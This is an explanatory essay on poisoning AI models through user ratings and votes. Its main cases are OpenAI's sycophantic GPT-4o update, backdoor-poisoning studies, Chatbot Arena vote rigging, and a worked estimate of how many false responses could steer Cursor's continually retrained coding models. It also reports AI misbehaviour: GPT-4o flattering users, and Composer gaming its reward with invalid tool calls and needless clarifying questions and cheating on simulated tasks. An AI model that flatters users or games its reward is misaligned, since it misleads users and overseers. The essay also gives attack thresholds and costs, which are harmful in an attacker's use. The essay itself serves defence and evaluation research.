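Large services train models on users' ratings. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, reinforce their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that the update added a reward signal (a score the model is trained to increase) based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

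The ratings were only part of the cause. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The company thought the ratings had probably amplified the problem because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

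OpenAI did not describe an attack. Honest users can produce this effect without coordinating, just by rating what they like. The episode shows that ratings can influence a widely used model, but not that 200 ratings could. OpenAI did not say how many ratings there were, what period they came from, or how it turned them into a reward signal.

OpenAI corrected the fault fairly quickly. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But this fault affected conversations on every subject. A false claim about one obscure company could last much longer, because few people would see it.

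Testing before the release did not stop the update. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. A small trial that relies on ratings can have the same weakness as the training data, because the same preference for flattery affects both.

### Does the share or the count matter?

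A quiet period raises the share of poisoned examples but not their number, so it helps an attacker only if the share matters.

In backdoor attacks, which teach a model a hidden response to a particular phrase, called the trigger, the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Alexandra Souly and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch and taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

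Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. With GPT-3.5, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made a backdoor work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. In attacks like these, an attacker gains almost nothing by waiting until few honest users are active, and collecting more honest data does not solve the problem.

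Honest data probably does so little here because ordinary users never type the trigger, so nothing in their data contradicts the backdoor. Retraining on examples that do contradict it can work well. In one test, a backdoor made a poisoned GPT-3.5 model switch from English to German. The researchers retrained the model on 100 examples that taught it to answer German questions in English, and the backdoor's success rate fell below 30%.

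The timing of the poisoned examples also mattered. When they all came at the start of fine-tuning, later clean training mostly removed the backdoor. Placing 100 or more at the end worked well, unless the developer was by then making ever smaller adjustments to the model. Tolpegin and colleagues found a similar advantage for late attacks in federated learning. Old poison may therefore fade in a model that a developer keeps updating, and an attacker would gain most by acting shortly before someone copies or releases the model.

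A quiet period can still help the attacker if the developer trains on only a sample of the ratings. The attack's success may depend on the number of poisoned ratings used in training, but with random sampling that number depends on their share of all ratings collected. Suppose an attacker submits 1,000 poisoned ratings and the developer picks 10,000 ratings at random for training. If the service collected a million ratings in total, the sample will contain about 10 poisoned ones. If it collected 100,000, the sample will contain about 100.

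### When more honest data helps

An older experiment seems to suggest that the attacker's share of the ratings matters. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied a paid rater who adds a trigger to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as better, so that the finished model will obey any harmful request containing the trigger. The chatbot learned from a reward model, a second model trained to predict the ratings.

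Poisoning 0.5% of the data reduced the reward model's accuracy at recognizing the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. But the attacker had to mislabel about 5% of the data for the backdoor to carry over to the chatbot. A smaller share was enough if the attack concerned a single topic, such as murder, or if training lasted longer.

The dataset had a fixed size of about 42,500 comparisons, so raising the poisoned share also raised the number of poisoned comparisons. The result therefore does not show that 5% would be the threshold in a larger dataset. It does show that a reward model can make poisoning harder, and Hillel and colleagues trained their model directly on the ratings, without a reward model. Theory also gives some reason for caution about whether a small number of false preferences is enough. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites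 an analysis by Nika and colleagues, who found that an attacker may need to add a large set of false preferences to mislead this kind of training.

Clean data can also weaken an attack that has no trigger. Schrodi and colleagues studied how one model passes a preference to another through seemingly unrelated training data. When a quarter of the data came from a model without that preference, the second model barely acquired it.

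### When more honest data makes a backdoor stronger

In some cases, adding clean data strengthens the attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They trained a second copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained German. The copy kept answering in English. They then added 100,000 ordinary lists written for users with other names. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never in tests where the prompt didn't mention him.

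The likely explanation is contrast. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so training can link the hidden behavior to either. Clean examples of the same task without Michael rule out the task and leave the name. The researchers describe this with a simple formula for how much of the behavior appears when someone uses the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*))

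*p* is the number of poisoned examples, *n* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The paper's illustrative constants are *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. With these constants and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data. It rises to 63% with 5,000 closely matching clean examples and to 76% with 100,000. If the clean data is unrelated, L stays at 3% however much the developer adds.

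Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in other settings. In one, they trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks, each with an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. Under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers, such as harmful advice, 6.7% of the time. When four fifths of the training examples were honest answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7%. Without the instruction, the rate stayed close to the untrained model's.

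The effect requires a trigger and enough poisoned examples, about 500 in one version of the German experiment. It also depends on clean data that resembles the poisoned examples. The language experiments used small models and supervised training rather than ratings, so the effect may be weaker or absent in a commercial chatbot.

A quiet period could be the worst time for an attacker to plant this kind of backdoor, because the backdoor needs honest examples to provide the contrast. For the same reason, a developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone may find nothing wrong.

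The same mechanism might protect ordinary users from the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, where the instruction to choose at random resembles a trigger. If many honest users asked the same question without that instruction and upvoted true answers, the model might learn to give the false answer only when the instruction is present. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Chatbot Arena: votes that honest votes can dilute

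Votes on chatbot answers also produce public rankings, and there the share clearly matters. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a user asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then calculates a score for each model that best explains all the results. If models A and B have scores *s* and *t*, the predicted chance that A wins is

e^*s* / (e^*s* + e^*t*)

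The site hides the models' names to prevent favoritism. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) showed that a chosen model's answers could still be recognized with over 95% accuracy for most of the models tested. The researchers then simulated attacks on a copy of the ranking with about 1.7 million real votes. A "battle" in the table is one comparison between two models. The attacker voted only after recognizing the target model, and so cast no vote in most battles.

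| Model's starting rank | Votes it already had | Target rank | False votes needed | Battles needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47,703 | 4 | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5 | 47,703 | 1 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129 | 2,443 | 128 | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129 | 2,443 | 125 | 381 | 24,000 |

Models with few votes were generally easier to move in the ranking. The site also shows new models more often, so an attacker would need fewer battles to find them. A model's first days on the site are therefore a start-up period, like the first hour of a Reddit post. An ordinary quiet night should help an attacker much less, because the ranking combines votes from a long period.

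An attacker can also raise a model's rank by voting in battles that don't involve it, for example against its closest rival. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that 20,000 false votes raised models by about 10 places on average when the attacker also used these battles, compared with about four when the attacker favored only the target model.

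Min and colleagues also found that adding up to 100,000 honest votes reduced an attacker's gain by only about one place. This isn't strong evidence that honest votes don't dilute an attack, because the ranking already contained about 1.5 million votes and the new ones increased the total by less than 7%.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *Leaderboard Hacking*. They varied the size of a dataset of about 100,000 votes from a quarter of the original to double. The same percentage of false votes produced about the same rise in rank at every size, so the number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total. At the original size, moving a model up two or three places took under 2% of the votes, or fewer than 2,000. LMArena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, 2% of which is more than 100,000.

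However, close rankings remain vulnerable even with more votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the order of the top models. An attacker can't delete other people's votes, but the result shows how small the gaps between leading models can be.

### Defending the rankings

Huang and colleagues reported the weakness to Chatbot Arena in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defenses. The developers said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. They already used bot detection and limited how often people could vote, and they were adding a login and tests to distinguish people from programs. The researchers estimated that an attack would cost about $440 if the site had no protection, mainly to build the tool that recognizes the target model. If the site rejected repeated questions, each battle would cost about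 $2.20, so the 18,000 battles in the table's first row would cost about $40,000.

The site can also look for people whose votes differ from everyone else's. Attackers can avoid detection by following the public ranking whenever their target model isn't involved. The researchers suggest publishing a slightly altered ranking to detect anyone who copies it, though this makes the ranking less accurate for everyone else. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradicted a model's past record, but their best attacks still raised the target model by at least six places.

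Users can manipulate rankings even when they vote honestly. Fleisig and colleagues simulated people who always ask questions in a language that suits their favored model and then vote for the better answer. Questions in Hungarian raised one model from 33rd to 18th place. As few as 500 such questions could change some rankings.

The researchers suggest grouping similar questions and giving each group equal weight, so that a large number of Hungarian questions could not dominate the ranking. But if Hungarian had only 50 honest votes and counted as much as English, a few dozen false votes in Hungarian could have more effect than thousands in English. A site could avoid this by leaving out groups with too few votes.

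## Cursor: a coding model retrained on its users every few hours

Hillel and colleagues poisoned one batch of ratings and trained a model on it once. Cursor, a program in which developers write code with AI, has trained a model on user feedback several times a day. It records what developers do with the model's code, turns their reactions into rewards and uses those to adjust the model's weights. Developers don't have to click a thumbs up or down.

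SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026, according to Cursor (2026). The program was renamed Grok Build on November 30, according to *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026). Most public information about the training dates from before the sale.

### Two training loops

Tab, the smaller of Cursor's two models, predicts a developer's next edit, which the developer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) that Tab runs whenever someone types or moves the cursor, over 400 million times a day. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update.

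Composer is a larger model that handles whole requests, reading files, running commands and changing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes its training. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from sessions with the current version and converts users' reactions into rewards. It then updates the weights and tests the new version, including on its own coding benchmark, CursorBench. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

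In a trial on Composer 1.5, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often after this training and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These measures suggest which reactions matter, but Cursor keeps the details private, so an attacker would have to guess. In Sequoia Capital's spring 2026 podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, declined to describe the reward signal.

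Live feedback is only the last stage of training. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the main training used tasks that imitate real Cursor sessions. Cassano explained that a model must already be good before people will use it enough to provide feedback. This limits how much live feedback can teach the model, but Souly and colleagues found that poisoned data tends to have longer-lasting effects when it arrives late in training.

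It is unclear whether the loop still runs. Cursor says that Grok 4.5, which it trained with SpaceX, learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including real sessions. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a longer training run on harder tasks but does not mention live feedback.

### The reward for a suggestion

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate Tab's reward with a simple rule. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

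0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so training pushes the model to show suggestions that users accept more than a quarter of the time and to hold back the rest. The real reward also accounts for a suggestion's length and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and its acceptance rate was 28% higher, which works out to almost the same number of accepted suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions.

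Cursor updates the weights using a method called policy gradient:

direction of change = average of [reward × ∇ log P(suggestion | code)]

P(suggestion | code) is the probability that the model makes a particular suggestion given particular code. The ∇ term is the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way.

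The average is correct only if the suggestions came from the model that Cursor is now updating. After an update, the old data come from the previous version, so Cursor has to release the new one and collect users' reactions to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues add that using older data would make it easier to push a behavior past the point where it helps. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) also found it critical to learn from the current model's own experience, although they tested this on text games.

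Collection windows stay short because training needs fresh data. Cassano said Cursor was trying to shorten Composer's interval further while it worked out the right training settings, but would later have to lengthen it because the model's tasks were getting longer.

### How many responses an attacker would need

Cursor's 400 million requests a day average about 33 million every two hours. The table shows how many extra responses would give an attacker a 1% share of one two-hour window. Apart from the daily total, the figures are invented.

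| Feedback counted | Honest responses | Responses needed for a 1% share |
|---|---|---|
| All of Tab, average traffic | 33 million | 340,000 |
| All of Tab, a fifth of average traffic | 6.7 million | 67,000 |
| One rarely used code library | 500 | 5 |

The numbers in the first two rows are too high, because many requests produce no suggestion and so no reaction. The two hours also include the time Cursor needs to release the new version, so the real window is shorter.

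Someone who accepted or rejected a suggestion every five seconds could supply 1,440 responses in two hours. The attack in the first row would need more than 230 such people, and the one in the second row about 47. Cursor does have quiet periods, since Cassano said the company borrowed computers from its live service for training when usage was lowest. The size of the drop in usage isn't public.

Waiting for the quiet period in the table cuts the number of responses an attacker needs by a factor of five, while choosing the rare library cuts it by a factor of about 67,000 at any hour.

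But a 1% share would usually change little. Under the simplified reward, attackers who want Tab to make a bad suggestion have to raise that suggestion's overall acceptance rate above 25%. If the suggestion gets 500 honest responses, the number of false acceptances they need depends on how often honest users accept it.

| Honest users who accept the suggestion | False acceptances needed | Attacker share |
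|---|---|---|
| 24% | 7 | 1.4% |
| 20% | 34 | 6.4% |
| 5% | 134 | 21% |

Even 134 false acceptances would be a tiny part of an update that averages millions of responses. They could reverse the direction the model moves on that one suggestion, but they could not move it far. Attackers would probably have to continue for many windows, so a single quiet night would give them little advantage.

Pushing a bad suggestion also exposes it to more honest users, whose rejections count against it in the next window. The effect of suppressing a good suggestion may last longer. If honest users accept it 40% of the time, attackers need just over 300 false rejections to bring the acceptance rate below 25%. The model then shows it less often, so fewer honest users get the chance to accept it and bring the rate back up.

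Cursor could pool feedback on rare topics for longer before using it. A full day of feedback would include 6,000 honest responses about the library instead of 500, so an attacker would need 12 times as many false ones. But much of that data would come from earlier versions of the model, which Cursor's short cycle is meant to avoid.

If each batch closed after a fixed number of responses instead of a fixed time, a group that could submit only a limited number of false responses would have the same share of a batch at night as during the day. Like a minimum round size in federated learning, this would not stop a group that can keep responding all night. Cursor's posts say that the training needs large batches but not how Cursor decides when a batch is complete.

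Composer may become more exposed as its tasks get longer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect users to give feedback less often, after judging a complete piece of work. Each false response would then be a larger share of the total. They were also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. In a company with 200 developers, two attackers would be 1% of the users, though they would first need access to accounts there.

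### What the release tests would catch

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Composer's training twice rewarded the wrong behavior. Both cases came from faults in the reward, not from attacks by users.

Composer calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally threw out examples with an invalid tool call, so these calls carried no penalty. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

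The second fault was less obvious. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. If Cursor had not intervened, Composer would have made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

Versions with this habit had probably passed the release tests, since live training uses the reactions of people who already have the model. Monitoring worked because the habit changed an overall statistic. But a bad suggestion for the rare library in the example would affect about 0.0015% of Tab's traffic, too little to show up in any overall statistic.

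CursorBench should catch an update that makes Composer much worse at programming. It is less likely to catch one that makes Composer recommend an insecure setting in a rarely used library, unless a test covers that library. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* acknowledges that existing benchmarks poorly measure some behavior, such as communication style. It also describes more cheating in simulated tasks, which the company found with monitoring tools. In one case, the model recovered a deleted part of a program from a leftover file instead of working it out.

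Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training because real users notice bad work, so each attempt becomes "a bug report". This is convincing for faults that affect everyone, but much less so for an attack on a rare topic, because the attackers supply a large part of the reactions that are supposed to reveal the problem.

Comparing each version only with the one before it could also miss a gradual decline. At five hours per cycle, Cursor could release 33 versions in a week. If each lost half a point on a safety test, and a drop that small could not be distinguished from chance, the total loss could reach 16 points without any single release looking bad. Comparing every version with one fixed, well-tested version would reveal the accumulated loss.

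Frequent updates make some mistakes easier to fix, because Cursor can replace a bad version within hours. A problem that nobody notices for a week is harder to fix, because returning to the version before it would discard about 33 versions and a week of honest training.

### Poisoning one stage of training

Research on continual learning often trains a model on a sequence of separate tasks, such as recognizing one group of images and then another. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who can see and alter the data for only one of these tasks and has no access to the model. "Exemplar-free" means the model keeps no examples from earlier tasks to train on again.

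Poisoning one stage of training with standard image corruptions made the model worse at tasks it had already learned and less able to learn new ones. The researchers propose detecting a poisoned task from its task vector, the difference between the model's weights before and after training on that task. Cursor could examine its updates in a similar way, although a small attack hidden among millions of honest responses would probably leave a much fainter trace than a whole corrupted task.

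The parallel with Cursor is limited because these were image models and the attack made them worse in general, which is the kind of damage CursorBench is best suited to detect. A hidden behavior would be harder to spot. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* introduces two backdoors designed to survive later updates. One interferes with the training of a single task. The other changes how training calculates errors, which an ordinary user of a coding tool could not do.

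### Safety evaluations that lapse

A safety evaluation normally tests a fixed model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that the results lose their value when the weights keep changing, because people use a different model from the one evaluators tested.

This can happen without an attacker. In the article's main example, an imaginary coding assistant refuses some requests about security flaws, and many of the people who object are security professionals with good reasons for asking. If the assistant learns from whatever satisfies them, it may gradually refuse less, making the original test of its refusals out of date. A coordinated group could speed this up by objecting to refusals and rewarding the answers that follow. Safety training is vulnerable because it is stored in the same weights as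 everything else the model learns.

Cursor's loop is a milder case than the one the article describes. Each version of Composer stayed fixed while people used it, and Cursor tested every version before release. But outside evaluators can't keep up with a five-hour cycle. If they spent a week evaluating one version, their report would describe a model about 33 releases old.

The article suggests limiting how far a model may move from its tested state before it is evaluated again, and logging what it learns from users. After an attack, the logs could show which updates used the bad feedback. The article says none of these ideas is fully developed, and in January 2026 it described continual learning at scale as still fairly distant for the most advanced models. Composer 2 is more specialized than those models, but according to Sequoia Capital it already has a trillion weights.

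In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues propose testing both how a system behaves at release and where its later learning could lead. In an isolated environment, evaluators would let copies of the system learn from many different experiences, including some chosen by an attacker. One of the paper's examples is a series of harmless-looking chemistry questions that slowly weakens a model's refusals. The paper also proposes monitors that predict how a deployed system will change.

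They set aside new versions released by a developer, which arguably include Cursor's, and concentrate on systems that adapt on their own. Their method would still suit Cursor. The company could feed a copy of Composer a week of simulated feedback with a 1% or 5% attacker share on one topic and measure how far its answers moved, which can only be estimated from the examples above.

### Tay, Gmail and the record of real attacks

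The best-known attack on a system that learned from users targeted Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Microsoft withdrew it within a day, after it posted racist and sexist messages. Peter Lee, then a Microsoft vice president, blamed a coordinated attack by some users.

Many of the worst posts came from people telling Tay to repeat their words, which one person could do no matter how many honest users were online. It is not clear how much of the rest came from learning. The attack happened during Tay's start-up period, probably because the launch attracted attention rather than because few honest people were talking to it.

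The attacks on Gmail's spam filter are closer to false feedback on a coding model. Gmail users can mark a message as "not spam", and the filter learns from these reports. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that spammers had reported huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate in at least four large attempts to mislead the filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. The period includes Christmas and New Year, but this isn't evidence that the spammers were waiting for a lull.

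Bursztein recommended limiting how much of the training data a small group of accounts or internet addresses can supply, and comparing each new filter with the old one before release. Both measures would suit Cursor, but the limit would have to apply to each topic separately, because a group that supplies only 134 of 33 million responses could still supply a large share of those about one library.

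People have attacked systems that learn from users, including Tay and Gmail, and Gmail's attackers did it by submitting false feedback in bulk. There appears to be no public record of anyone doing this to a continually trained language model, or of anyone timing an attack on a system's training to a quiet period. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a narrow attack could easily go unnoticed. Outsiders can look for suspicious patterns in the ratings X publishes, but only Cursor can check its own feedback data.
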